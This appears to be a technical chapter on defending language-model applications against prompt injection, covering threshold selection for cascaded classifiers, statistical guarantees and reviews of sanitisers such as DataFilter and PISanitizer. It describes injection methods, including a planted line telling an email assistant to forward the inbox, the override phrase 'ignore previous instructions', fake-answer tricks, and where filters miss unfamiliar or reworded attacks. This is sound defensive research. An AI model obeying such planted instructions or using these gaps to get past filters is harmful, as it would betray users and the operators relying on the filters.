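A team that can't quantify the harm from errors often still knows its limits. Its reviewers may have time for 1,000 inputs a day, its users may accept a delay of a tenth of a second, or its managers may tolerate at most 40 missed attacks a day. The team can then try many pairs of thresholds on labelled data and keep a pair that meets these limits.

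### Sweeping both thresholds

The search requires three sets of labelled inputs: one to fit the calibration function, a validation set to choose the thresholds, and a test set that the team doesn't use until the choice is final. The team runs both stages on every validation input, including those the first stage would normally decide alone, so that it can calculate the result of any band without running either stage again. If the second stage is a person, the team can save work by requesting reviews only for inputs inside the widest band it would consider.

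For each pair of thresholds, the team counts the deferred inputs, the attacks that either stage allows and the benign inputs that either stage blocks. Fifty candidate values give 1,225 pairs. Plotting missed attacks against the deferral rate makes it easy to discard any pair that defers more inputs and misses more attacks than another pair, unless it blocks fewer benign inputs.

Suppose that the email filter's scores on an ordinary day look like this:

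| Score | Attacks | Benign inputs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Below 0.05 | 20 | 97,530 |
| 0.05 to 0.2 | 80 | 920 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 150 | 400 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 160 | 30 |
| Above 0.95 | 440 | 20 |

With the fallible reviewer from the previous section, who blocks 10% of benign inputs and allows 5% of attacks, a small part of the sweep gives these results:

| Band | Reviews | Attacks missed | Benign inputs blocked | Accuracy |
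|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (cutoff at 0.5) | 0 | 250 | 150 | 99.600% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 800 | 115 | 100 | 99.785% |
| 0.2 to 0.95 | 990 | 123 | 73 | 99.804% |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 1,550 | 32 | 282 | 99.686% |
| 0.05 to 0.8 | 1,800 | 39 | 192 | 99.769% |
| 0.05 to 0.95 | 1,990 | 47 | 165 | 99.788% |

A team with time for 1,000 reviews would choose the band from 0.2 to 0.8, which misses the fewest attacks within that limit. A team that may miss at most 40 attacks can choose either 0.05 to 0.5 or 0.05 to 0.8. The first needs 250 fewer reviews but blocks 90 more benign emails. The widest band needs the most reviews and misses more attacks than either of these. The most accurate band, 0.2 to 0.95, misses 123 attacks.

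Validation sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than real traffic, which distorts the measured deferral rate. The band from 0.2 to 0.8 defers 30% of attacks and 0.5% of benign emails. It would defer 15% of inputs on a validation set with equal numbers of each, but it defers 0.8% of the filter's traffic. The team should measure the two rates separately and weight each by its class's share of real traffic.

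The winning pair of thresholds' result is partly luck, because the pair is the best of many on one sample. The team therefore fixes the thresholds and runs them once on the test set. Rafe and Das chose every cascade threshold on data separate from the items they scored, because choosing the threshold with the highest accuracy on those items would overstate a deployed cascade's performance. If the fixed pair breaks a limit on the test set, the team needs both new thresholds and a new test set, because the old test set has influenced the team's choice.

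### What deferral adds to accuracy

Deferral can change only the decisions on deferred inputs. Rafe and Das express this as an identity:

cascade accuracy = A₁ + e·Δ.

Here A₁ is the first stage's accuracy when it classifies every input, e is the deferral rate, and Δ is the second stage's accuracy on the deferred inputs minus the first stage's accuracy on those inputs.

With a cutoff at 0.5, the first stage would be right on 550 of the 800 emails that score between 0.2 and 0.8, or 68.75%. The reviewer is right on 735, or 91.875%, which is 23.125 percentage points higher. These emails make up 0.008 of the total, so deferring them raises overall accuracy by 0.008 × 23.125 = 0.185 points, from 99.6% to 99.785%.

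The identity weights both kinds of error equally, so using it to choose the band can give the wrong one for a safety filter. Two ways of widening a 0.2–0.8 band show the problem.

Widening the uncertain band can help even when it slightly lowers accuracy. Reducing the lower threshold to 0.05 defers another 1,000 emails, 80 of them attacks. Without review, the first stage allows them all and classifies 920 correctly. The reviewer misses four attacks and blocks 92 benign emails, so classifies 904 correctly but misses 76 fewer attacks. At the previous section's costs (100 for a missed attack, 1 for a blocked benign email and 0.5 for a review), the cost of handling these emails falls from 8,000 to 992.

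Raising the upper threshold to 0.95 instead improves accuracy but also increases the cost. It defers another 190 emails, 160 of them attacks. The first stage would block all 190 and be right about 160. The reviewer misses eight attacks and blocks three benign emails, so is right about 179. Because the first stage would have blocked those eight attacks, the cost rises from 30 to 898.

Applying the identity to attacks and benign inputs separately solves this problem. Review raises the share of attacks stopped from zero to 95% among those added at the band's lower edge, but lowers it from 100% to 95% among those added at the upper edge.

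Rafe and Das also point out that a cascade is more accurate than its second stage alone only if the first stage is more accurate than the second on the inputs it keeps. A team whose second stage is a model could run that model on everything, so it should check this condition before building a cascade for accuracy. If it doesn't hold, the cascade can only save time or money.

### GuardChain on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

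Majhi and colleagues tested GuardChain on familiar and unfamiliar attacks, which makes it a useful case for judging the width of an uncertain band. They collected 43,523 prompts, 55% of them malicious, from nine public sources. In the familiar test, the training and test prompts came from all nine sources. In the unfamiliar test, they trained the classifiers on four sources and tested them on 3,196 attacks and 100 benign prompts from the other five. In a third test, they disguised the familiar prompts by replacing letters with digits, adding spelling mistakes and inserting invisible characters.

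GuardChain has three stages. A list of text patterns classifies some prompts immediately. LightGBM, a set of decision trees that uses word and character frequencies, scores the rest. Prompts scoring within 0.15 of 0.5 fall in the uncertain band and go to Mamba-130M, a small neural network that runs on a GPU. The table gives F1 scores for two widths of the band and for each model alone.

| Test prompts | LightGBM alone | Pipeline, ±0.05 | Pipeline, ±0.15 | Mamba alone | Sent to Mamba at ±0.15 |
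|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar sources | 0.968 | 0.911 | 0.912 | 0.960 | 1.9% |
| Disguised | 0.948 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 3.8% |
| Unseen sources | 0.412 | 0.478 | 0.573 | 0.981 | 20.3% |

The wider band makes almost no difference on familiar prompts. Only 1.9% of them fall inside it, so a third stage could raise accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points.

On unseen sources, the wider band raises F1 by 0.095 and defers about 669 of the 3,296 prompts to Mamba. The first two stages alone classify 986 prompts correctly, and the full pipeline classifies 1,379 correctly. Mamba therefore gets 393 more of the deferred prompts right than the first two stages do, a gain of 59 percentage points on those prompts. Deferral works very well for the prompts that reach Mamba, but most of the attacks are never deferred.

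Majhi and colleagues report that 2,307 attacks, or 72.2%, scored too confidently benign to enter the band, but that is the number the first two stages miss when there is no third stage. With the band at ±0.15, the third stage, Mamba, catches 397 of them, leaving 1,910, or 59.8% of all attacks. Mamba alone misses about 80 attacks in this test, so at least about 1,830 of the 1,910 must have bypassed it.

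F1 makes Mamba look safer to use alone than it is. Attacks make up 97% of the unfamiliar test, so a filter that blocked everything would score an F1 of 0.985, slightly more than Mamba's 0.981. Mamba also wrongly blocks 42 of the 100 benign prompts, whereas the pipeline blocks seven. Sending Mamba much more traffic would catch more attacks but could also cause many more false alarms.

### Why GuardChain does worse than its own classifier

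On familiar prompts, the pipeline's F1 is 0.912, compared with 0.968 for LightGBM alone. The text patterns and LightGBM together score only 0.909, so the loss occurs before any prompt reaches Mamba. Majhi and colleagues don't explain the drop, but their figures suggest that the text patterns cause it.

A fall from 0.968 to 0.909 corresponds to between 340 and 410 extra errors, depending on whether they are misses or false alarms. The position of the band can't explain that many. The band is centred on 0.5, while LightGBM's best single cutoff was 0.33, but only about 110 prompts scored inside the band, so moving the cutoff from 0.33 to 0.5 can't have changed enough decisions. The patterns settled 1,051 prompts, or 18%, which is enough that they could explain the fall.

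The other two tests fit this explanation. The patterns settled about 4.5% of the disguised prompts, and F1 fell by only 0.006. They settled almost none of the prompts from unseen sources, and F1 didn't fall at all. Under Rafe and Das's condition, a pattern list in front of LightGBM lowers accuracy if it is less accurate than LightGBM on the prompts it settles. A team can check for this by measuring each stage's errors on the inputs it settles. The team could then turn unreliable patterns into features for the classifier instead of using them to settle prompts.

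A fixed width can also fail when the cutoff is near one end of the scale. In a separate test on toxic comments, LightGBM's best cutoff was 0.15. A margin of 0.15 on either side extends the band to zero and includes the harmless comments, and Majhi and colleagues report that the filter deferred 99.5% of inputs. Sweeping the lower and upper thresholds separately avoids this.

### A wider sweep on disguised prompts

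In an appendix, Majhi and colleagues widen the band to as much as ±0.35 on the disguised prompts. They do this once with LightGBM and once with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier, as the stage before Mamba.

| Band | LightGBM: deferred | LightGBM: F1 | SVM: deferred | SVM: F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 ± 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.346 | 6.1% | 0.492 |
| 0.5 ± 0.15 | 11.3% | 0.429 | 19.3% | 0.590 |
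| 0.5 ± 0.25 | 20.0% | 0.514 | 35.9% | 0.717 |
| 0.5 ± 0.35 | 34.4% | 0.645 | 54.6% | 0.825 |

With both classifiers, F1 keeps rising as the uncertain band widens, up to the widest band tested, but the most accurate version defers more than half its inputs.

These results come from the test prompts, so the score at the best-looking width isn't a fair estimate of how that width would perform on new prompts. They also conflict with the main results, where the pipeline with LightGBM scored 0.943 on disguised prompts at ±0.05, compared with 0.346 in the appendix sweep. The LightGBM in the main results may have been trained on disguised prompts and the one in the appendix only on plain ones, but Majhi and colleagues don't say so. If that is the reason, the sweep also tests unfamiliar inputs, and it agrees with the result for unseen sources.

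They also trained a router to choose which prompts to defer, using LightGBM's score and five simple properties of the text. They set its cutoff on held-out familiar prompts. On the familiar test, the router deferred 1.1% of prompts and slightly outperformed a fixed band of ±0.10. On disguised prompts, it deferred only 0.4% and had an F1 of 0.314, compared with 0.387 for the fixed band. The cutoff reflected how reliable LightGBM was on familiar prompts, so the router relied on it too often on disguised ones.

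The saving from GuardChain is also smaller than reported. Rafe and Das give the cost of a cascade as a fraction of the cost of running the second stage on everything:

cost fraction = (k₁ + e·k₂) / k₂,

where k₁ and k₂ are the costs per input of the two stages, assuming that deferred inputs cost the same as others. Majhi and colleagues estimate $2.77 per million prompts for LightGBM and $6.80 for Mamba, and $3.58 for the pipeline on unseen sources. That last figure charges deferred prompts only for Mamba, although LightGBM has already scored them. Including both costs gives 2.77 + 0.203 × 6.80, or about $4.15, which is 61% of the cost of using Mamba for everything.

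### COGNIT-Guard and a live test on 130 queries

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) describes a filter for Chinese legal and compliance questions, many of which, like the security trainer's email, mention crimes for legitimate reasons. The first stage is a decision-tree classifier that runs on an ordinary processor. It defers an input when the more likely class has a probability below 0.70, so the uncertain band runs from 0.30 to 0.70. The second stage, Laya, is a language model with 322 million parameters that runs on a specialised chip and outputs a decision without writing text.

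Chen used 70% of the data for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and chose the threshold on the validation set. The method minimises errors within a limit on average delay and adds a penalty for false alarms. A filter for prompt injections would normally penalise missed attacks more.

In the live test, the cascade deferred seven of 130 queries and answered 129 correctly, with no false alarms among 48 benign queries. Chen's figures imply that the first stage alone would have answered 126 correctly. The second stage corrected three of the seven deferred queries, which raised accuracy on those queries by 43 percentage points. Because only 5.4% of queries were deferred, overall accuracy rose by 2.3 points.

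Such a small test can't establish much about the second stage. If the second stage misclassified a third of deferred queries, it would still have about a 6% chance of getting all seven right. With no false alarms among 48 queries, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 6% at 95% confidence.

Chen also ran an offline sweep on 635 queries, 238 of them benign. The numbers of errors below follow from the published rates.

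| Confidence threshold | Uncertain band | Deferred | False alarms (of 238) | Violations missed (of 397) |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | None | 0% | 6 | 12 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 8.3% | 6 | 11 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 to 0.80 | 33.7% | 0 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 61.3% | 0 | 9 |
| 1.00 | Everything | 100% | 1 | 6 |

The threshold used in the live test corrects only one error on the held-out data. Raising it to 0.80 corrects eight more but defers a third of all queries. Raising it further to 0.90 defers about 175 more queries and corrects no additional errors. At least three violations fall outside even the 0.90 band because the first stage is over 90% confident that they are harmless, and only the second stage catches them.

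The sweep is somewhat less reliable than its size suggests, because 28 of its violations also appeared in the original training file. The jump between 0.70 and 0.80 depends on eight queries, so it could well appear elsewhere in another sample.

Average delay can mislead. Queries that the first stage settled took 38.9 milliseconds, and deferred queries took 89.5. The overall average was 41.6 milliseconds, but the slowest 5% of queries took more than 76. If a team promises that 95% of queries will finish within a limit that the second stage can't meet, it must keep the deferral rate below 5%, even if the average delay is low.

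Laya takes only 21.8 milliseconds to run, less than the first stage, which is meant to be faster. Sending a query to Laya adds another 28.8 milliseconds, so using it for every query would take about 51 milliseconds per query, nine more than the cascade takes. On familiar prompts, GuardChain's cascade is slower and less accurate than Mamba alone, averaging 33 milliseconds compared with Mamba's 24.

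### SafeLens and a wider band that added only delay

*SAFELENS* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to videos. Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal representation of a vision-language model and assigns the video to one of six kinds of violation or to "safe". If the probe's highest probability is below a threshold, the vision-language model reasons in text about the video, using captions of individual frames and the probe's scores. The probe takes about 0.04 seconds, and the reasoning takes about five seconds.

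They chose a threshold of 0.9 by checking the probe's reliability on 644 validation videos. At that threshold, the probe classified 67.4% of the videos itself and was correct on 94.9% of those. Its ECE over all the videos was 0.054. They call this threshold conservative and suggest a lower one for applications that need faster answers.

The paper's threshold sweep gives little reason to prefer 0.9. As the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.9, the cascade's accuracy stayed between 82.0% and 82.9%, with the highest value at 0.6, while average delay grew from 0.41 to 1.7 seconds. If each deferral takes about five seconds, the share of videos deferred rose from roughly 7% to 33%. Accuracy did not improve, so the second stage was evidently no better on average than the probe at classifying the additional deferred videos.

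Accuracy here is an average over the seven classes, so it can conceal a trade between false alarms and missed violations. Nahin and colleagues report results by class for 535 AI-generated videos that they kept for testing:

| System | Average accuracy | Safe videos recognised | Misinformation recognised | Average delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Probe alone | 73.1% | 87.6% | 52.0% | 0.04 s |
| Cascade at 0.9 | 76.7% | 79.5% | 76.4% | 1.76 s |
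| Reasoning on every video | 76.7% | 78.4% | 77.8% | 5.02 s |

The cascade matches the average accuracy of reasoning about every video and takes about a third of the time. It recognises far more misinformation than the probe, but wrongly flags 20.5% of safe videos, compared with the probe's 12.4%. A platform concerned mainly about violations might accept this more readily than one with mostly harmless videos.

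Nahin and colleagues also used the validation videos to select the training data, keeping only training videos that improved predictions on the validation set. The probe's 94.9% accuracy on the validation set is therefore probably higher than it would be on new videos. It would be cleaner to choose the threshold on videos that were not used to select the training data.

### Separate edges at Google and Anthropic

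The probe in SafeLens uses an architecture from Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The two edges of Google's band move separately, so choosing the band requires the full sweep over pairs of edges described above. SafeLens and COGNIT-Guard vary only one confidence threshold, so they can't devote more of their review capacity to likely misses than to likely false alarms.

The first stage in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* has no upper threshold, so there is only the lower one to sweep. Whether omitting the upper threshold is a good idea depends on how well the second stage handles obvious attacks. If the email filter deferred everything scoring above 0.05, it would send 2,450 emails a day to review and miss 69 attacks. With an upper threshold of 0.8, it sends 1,800 and misses 39. The extra misses arise because the reviewer is assumed to overlook 5% of attacks,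 however blatant. A second-stage classifier that almost never misses a blatant attack would add few misses and could correct the first stage's false alarms.

The version that sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage also shows the limit on savings. Even if the first stage used no compute, the cascade would still need about a tenth of the compute required to run the second stage on all traffic. The later version's much lower flag rate helps estimate how often the cascade interrupts users, but not how many attacks get through.

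### How much a finite sample can guarantee

A test set with no missed attacks doesn't prove that the filter misses none. If a share r of the allowed inputs are attacks, the chance of finding none among n randomly chosen allowed inputs is (1−r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After finding no attacks, the team can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about

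3/n.

To show that fewer than 0.5% of allowed inputs are attacks, the team has to check about 600 allowed inputs and find no attacks.

This result is weaker than it sounds when attacks are rare. If 1% of emails are attacks, a filter has to stop only about half of them to reduce the share of attacks among allowed emails to 0.5%. The bound also describes the average over all allowed inputs, and those just below the lower threshold are riskier than the rest. To check a threshold of 0.005 itself, the team would need about 600 inputs that score close to it.

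To bound the false-negative rate, the team has to count attacks instead of allowed inputs. The table gives the approximate number of attacks it needs for a 95% upper confidence bound of 5% or 1%.

| Attacks missed in the sample | Upper bound for n attacks | Attacks needed for 5% | Attacks needed for 1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 60 | 300 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 95 | 475 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 155 | 775 |

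If one email in 100 is an attack, finding 300 attacks means labelling about 30,000 random emails. Adding known attacks from elsewhere takes less labelling, but the bound then applies only to attacks like those.

These figures assume that the team fixed its thresholds before seeing the sample. If it instead tests many thresholds on the sample and keeps one that passes, it is more likely to end up with a bad threshold that passed by luck. Rafe and Das address this with a method called Learn-then-Test. They fix 50 candidate thresholds in advance and apply an exact binomial test to each to check whether the error rate on accepted inputs could exceed 5%. They limit the chance of a false pass to 0.2% per test, which keeps the overall chance across all 50 tests to at most 10%. They then use the lowest threshold that passes.

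The correction raises the amount of data needed, but by much less than a factor of fifty. A threshold with no observed errors needs 122 accepted inputs to pass, compared with 45 if it were the only candidate. For the 0.5% limit on allowed inputs, testing all 1,225 pairs in the earlier sweep at 95% overall confidence would take about 2,000 allowed inputs with no attacks among them, compared with 600 for a single pair. Using a separate test set is usually simpler, because the team only has to test the pair it has already chosen.

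### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to set a threshold directly from a limit on average loss. Suppose that the team has n labelled attacks and wants the cascade to miss at most a share α of future ones. It starts with a high lower threshold and reduces it until

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where k is the number of those n attacks that the cascade misses. With 199 attacks and a limit of 5%, it can accept up to nine misses.

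The reason for the added 1 is easiest to see with a perfect reviewer, when the cascade misses only attacks that score below the lower threshold. Suppose the team sets that threshold at the tenth-lowest score among its 199 attacks, so that nine fall below it. If the next attack comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the ten lowest places, so the probability of a miss is 10/200, or 5%.

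With this method, 19 attacks with no misses are enough to support a 5% limit on the miss rate, whereas the earlier bound needs about 60. The guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over the samples of 19 attacks the team might have drawn, and an individual sample can produce a bad threshold. If the team sets its threshold at the lowest of 19 attack scores, there is a 14% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 10%. Learn-then-Test instead bounds the probability of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit, which is more useful to a team that calibrates once and then runs the filter for months.

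The method requires a loss that never increases as the threshold moves in the chosen direction. Reducing the lower threshold meets this condition, because any attack it affects goes to review instead of being allowed. Raising the upper threshold doesn't meet it, so the team should fix the upper threshold first and then use the method to choose the lower one.

Both methods assume that calibration data and future inputs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Attackers break this assumption when they change tactics. GuardChain, at its usual band, missed 59.8% of attacks from five sources not seen in training. A guarantee of a 5% miss rate based on held-out prompts from its four training sources would not have covered those five.

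A team can get some warning of failures on new attacks by leaving entire sources out of both training and threshold selection, then checking the frozen thresholds on each of those sources separately. This doesn't guarantee performance on the next new attack, but it shows whether the chosen width depends on attacks the classifier has already seen. If the filter exceeds its limit on a left-out source, the team can widen the band and repeat the check on another. If the missed attacks score among the most ordinary benign inputs, a band wide enough to include them would defer too many benign inputs to be practical.

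## Sending uncertain inputs to sanitisation

Attackers often hide injections in documents that somebody needs. Suppose a customer's email asks about an invoice, and a line planted in the quoted text tells the assistant to forward the inbox. Blocking the email stops the attack but also discards the customer's question. A sanitiser deletes the planted line and passes the rest of the email to the assistant. Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, give the example of a 50-page financial report discarded because of one injected sentence. Zhong, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, call this a denial of service, because the application can't finish the user's task.

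A sanitiser can change a document in three ways:

- *Replacement* swaps the whole text for a fixed notice, such as "attachment withheld". No part of the attack survives, but neither does anything useful.
- *Deletion* cuts out suspect words or sentences and leaves the rest exactly as written.
- *Rewriting* has a language model write a new version. This can remove an instruction scattered through the text, but the model may also drop, add or alter harmless words.

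### DataFilter

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to copy out a document without its injected instructions. The filter receives the user's request along with the document, because harmless documents also contain instructions. An email headed "TODOs for the week", for example, is a list of commands that the user may want summarised. An early version that wasn't given the request stopped every attack on one benchmark, but it did so by deleting anything that looked like an instruction.

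They built the training data from about 19,000 harmless pairs of a request and a text:

1. Each pair appears once unchanged, so that the filter learns to copy clean documents in full.
2. Each pair appears three more times with a request from another pair planted in the text. The planted request is stated plainly, introduced by a phrase such as "ignore previous instructions", or placed after a fake answer that makes the user's task look finished. The correct output is the text without it.
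3. The planted request comes at the start in 20% of these copies, at the end in 20%, and at a random point in the rest.
4. In 35% of the attacked copies, some or all of the harmless text is missing. Early versions of the filter tended to invent an ending after deleting an attack, and these examples teach it to stop where the original stops.

Wang and colleagues compared DataFilter with Prompt Guard 2, which only blocks, and with PromptArmor, which uses a general-purpose language model to find any injected text and then deletes the closest match from the document. The team had to rebuild PromptArmor, and used GPT-4.1 as the detector. The table gives results in per cent. GPT-4o was the model under attack except where the table lists Llama.

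| Test | No defence | Prompt Guard | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Attacks that succeed** | | | | |
| AgentDojo, attack using details about the user and model | 42.5 | 35.7 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| InjecAgent, plain instruction | 34.4 | 33.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| SEP, instruction fitted to the user's task | 35.9 | 33.7 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| SEP on Llama 3.1 8B, fake answer first | 95.0 | 92.2 | 44.1 | 4.6 |
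| **Performance** | | | | |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 81.4 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 79.4 |
| AgentDojo tasks completed, same attack as above | 45.8 | 38.7 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| AlpacaEval2, answers preferred to GPT-4's | 54.0 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 54.1 |

AgentDojo has 97 tasks for an agent that uses several tools. InjecAgent simulates single tool calls, and SEP and AlpacaEval2 contain general requests.

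Under the AgentDojo attack, fewer attacks succeeded with Prompt Guard than with no defence, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. With DataFilter, it completed 72.4% of tasks because it could still use the documents. Wang and colleagues estimate that the filter adds less than 0.6 seconds and $0.0005 per task.

### PISanitizer

DataFilter learned from short texts. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PISanitizer*, designed a sanitiser for documents of several thousand words, in which an injection is a tiny part. An injection works only if a language model obeys it. They therefore tell a separate model to do anything the document asks, and measure which words drive its response:

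1. Llama 3.1 8B reads this order and the document, and produces a single token (a word or part of a word). The program discards the token, so obeying the attack does no harm.
2. For each token in the document, the program reads the attention weights, which measure how much the model drew on that token for its output. It averages the weights within each layer of the network and keeps the highest average.
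3. It smooths these values along the text, finds the peaks, and merges nearby peaks into groups, since an instruction is usually a run of neighbouring words.
4. It deletes the group with the highest weight if that weight exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the process, up to five times in all, in case there are several injections.

Geng and colleagues tested this on six sets of 100 long documents, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model under attack. The attack combined several standard tricks and was inserted at a random point. The first column below is an average over the six sets. The other columns give scores between 0 and 1 on two of the sets: HotpotQA, which has questions about several documents at once, and a task of matching a summary to one of 30 paragraphs.

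| Sanitiser | Attacks that succeed | HotpotQA, no attack | HotpotQA, attacked | Matching, no attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74% | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| PromptArmor (with GPT-4o) | 56% | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| DataFilter | 21% | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| PISanitizer | 0.3% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

PISanitizer removed an average of 0.81 tokens from clean documents. It removed about 90% of the injected text from attacked documents, and about 20% of what it deleted from them was harmless. Cleaning a document took about 1.8 seconds.

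It did worse on AgentDojo, where documents often contain instructions that the agent needs. Without attacks, task completion fell from 82% to 71%. Under attack, task completion rose from 40% to 67%, and the injection success rate fell from 48% to 3%. So each method did better in its own team's tests, which used the kind of document it was built for.

### Sentence-level and token-level deletion

SONAR, the method of Datta and colleagues, deletes whole sentences. It uses a natural language inference model, which estimates the probability that one text implies or contradicts another. For each sentence, SONAR computes an alignment score a, the probability that the user's request implies the sentence minus the probability that it contradicts it. A second score c is the probability that the sentence contradicts the request. Both are standardised within the document and combined:

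suspicion = Z(c) + Z(−a),

where Z is the number of standard deviations from the document's average. A sentence becomes a "seed" if its suspicion is at least 1.5 standard deviations above the average, or if it reads like a command. SONAR then extends the deletion to neighbouring sentences that fit the request poorly, and to those closely tied in meaning to a seed, such as "Here is my response:". If a harmless sentence lies between two suspicious ones, SONAR deletes it too.

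Datta and colleagues report that this brings attack success close to zero across several models and datasets. However, if no sentence stands out, SONAR still uses the most suspicious one as its seed, so it deletes at least one sentence from every document with two or more, including clean ones. Datta and colleagues consider the loss negligible, which is plausible for a long report but less so for a three-sentence email.

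Rennervate, the method of Zhong and colleagues, deletes individual tokens. A small trained detector scores each token using the attention patterns of the model that will use the document, then averages the scores of neighbouring tokens to determine which to delete. A long enough run of flagged tokens also counts as a detected attack, so the user can be warned. Rennervate needs access to that model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model cannot use it. PISanitizer avoids this problem by using the attention patterns of a separate, open model.

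### PromptArmor in an independent comparison

In *Self-Study Reconsidered*, Alimaskina, Shveykin and colleagues (2026) compared three sanitisers while studying language models that write questions and answers about documents for use as training data. They planted one of 17 kinds of instruction in the middle of each document excerpt and cleaned the excerpt before six open models read it. A judge model counted how many answers followed the planted instruction.

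| Sanitiser | Answers following the instruction | Clean text kept |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 87.7% | – |
| Keyword and pattern matching | 12.6% | 100.0% |
| DeBERTa classifier, applied to each segment | 22.0% | 93.0% |
| PromptArmor | 66.3% | 98.4% |

PromptArmor did worst by a wide margin, although Wang and colleagues had found it almost as good as DataFilter at stopping attacks on AgentDojo. The model behind it may explain part of the difference. Alimaskina and colleagues don't name that model, but the amount of clean text PromptArmor kept varied with the model answering the questions, while the amount the other two sanitisers kept did not. This suggests that each open model answering the questions also served as PromptArmor's detector. With the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, PromptArmor reduced compliance only from 70.5% to 67.3%. But PromptArmor also did poorly on long documents with GPT-4o, so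 a stronger detector isn't enough there.

The keyword filter's result probably overstates how well it works, because many of the planted instructions used standard override phrases and the test included no attacks reworded to avoid the filter's patterns. Even so, the filter often missed instructions spread over several lines, such as those disguised as a list of frequently asked questions.

### The band for a sanitiser

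The threshold formulas for a fallible reviewer also work for a sanitiser, with two residual costs in place of the reviewer's error rates. Let S be the average cost of attacks that survive cleaning, per attacked document, and D the average cost of damage to a benign document. With C_S as the cost of running the sanitiser, cleaning an input with attack probability p costs

C_S + p·S + (1−p)·D.

Comparing this with the costs of allowing and blocking gives

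lower = (C_S + D) / (C_FN − S + D),

upper = (C_FP − C_S − D) / (C_FP + S − D).

Suppose, as before, that a missed attack costs 100 and a blocked benign email costs 1. Running the sanitiser costs 0.01, 2% of attacks survive it, and it ruins 3% of benign emails, each of which counts as a blocked email. Then S is 2, D is 0.03, and the band runs from 0.04/98.03 to 0.96/2.97, or 0.0004 to 0.32. The fallible reviewer's band was much narrower, from 0.0063 to 0.068, mainly because each review cost 0.5.

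The next table keeps the same running cost and varies the residual costs. The second row roughly matches PISanitizer's results on AgentDojo. The third row uses the 83% success rate of an attack designed to beat DataFilter.

| Attacks that survive | Benign emails ruined | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 3% | 0.0004 | 0.32 |
| 6% | 11% | 0.0013 | 0.13 |
| 83% | 3% | 0.0023 | 0.011 |

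If most attacks survive, nearly everything that the first band would have cleaned should be blocked instead.

These formulas leave out the main benefit of a sanitiser. They count blocking an attacked email as free, although it loses the customer's question about the invoice. If cleaning saves contents worth R from each attacked email, blocking costs (1−p)·C_FP + p·R, and the upper threshold becomes

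upper = (C_FP − C_S − D) / (C_FP + S − D − R).

With R equal to 1, the same as for a benign email, the upper threshold in the first row rises from 0.32 to 0.49. The security trainer's email, which scored 0.40, now goes to the sanitiser instead of being blocked. If S + C_S is less than R, cleaning is better than blocking even when an email is certain to be an attack, so the filter needs no upper threshold. In this example, S + C_S is less than R only if the survival rate is below 1%.

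### When to clean everything

Sanitisers need little enough compute to run on every input. Running them on everything catches attacks that the first stage would have allowed, but it puts every clean document at risk of damage. Sanitising a group of low-scoring inputs is worthwhile if the share of attacks among them exceeds the lower threshold.

The next table applies this to an ordinary day of email filtering, assuming that 2% of attacks survive sanitisation and that the contents of attacked emails have no value. All three policies block every email scoring above 0.5.

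| Allowed without cleaning | Emails cleaned | Attacks that get through | Cost if 3% of benign emails are ruined | Cost if 0.5% are ruined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Below 0.2 | 550 | 103 | 10,468 | 10,458 |
| Below 0.05 | 1,550 | 25 | 2,665 | 2,632 |
| None | 99,100 | 5 | 4,607 | 2,135 |

About one in 5,000 emails scoring below 0.05 is an attack. Cleaning all of these emails stops about 20 more attacks a day, but if the sanitiser damages 3% of benign emails, it also ruins more than 2,900 of them. At a 0.5% damage rate, it ruins fewer than 500, and cleaning every email becomes the policy that does the least total harm. A sanitiser that hardly changes clean text, as PISanitizer did on long documents, is therefore a good candidate to run on every input. One that always deletes a sentence, like SONAR, benefits more from being run only on inputs above a score threshold.

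Wang et al. and Geng et al. ran their own sanitisers on every document, so their main results don't show how much sanitising only the documents in an uncertain band would save. Geng et al. came closer to measuring this in a side experiment that paired AttnTrace, which deletes the passages most responsible for a model's output, with different detectors that chose which documents to sanitise. On HotpotQA, DataSentinel flagged every document, clean or attacked, so AttnTrace sanitised them all. Prompt Guard flagged none of the clean documents and only 13% of the attacked ones.

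| Policy | Score, no attack | Score, attacked | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No cleaning | 0.59 | 0.24 | 66% |
| Clean everything (DataSentinel) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 5% |
| Clean what Prompt Guard flags | 0.59 | 0.29 | 56% |

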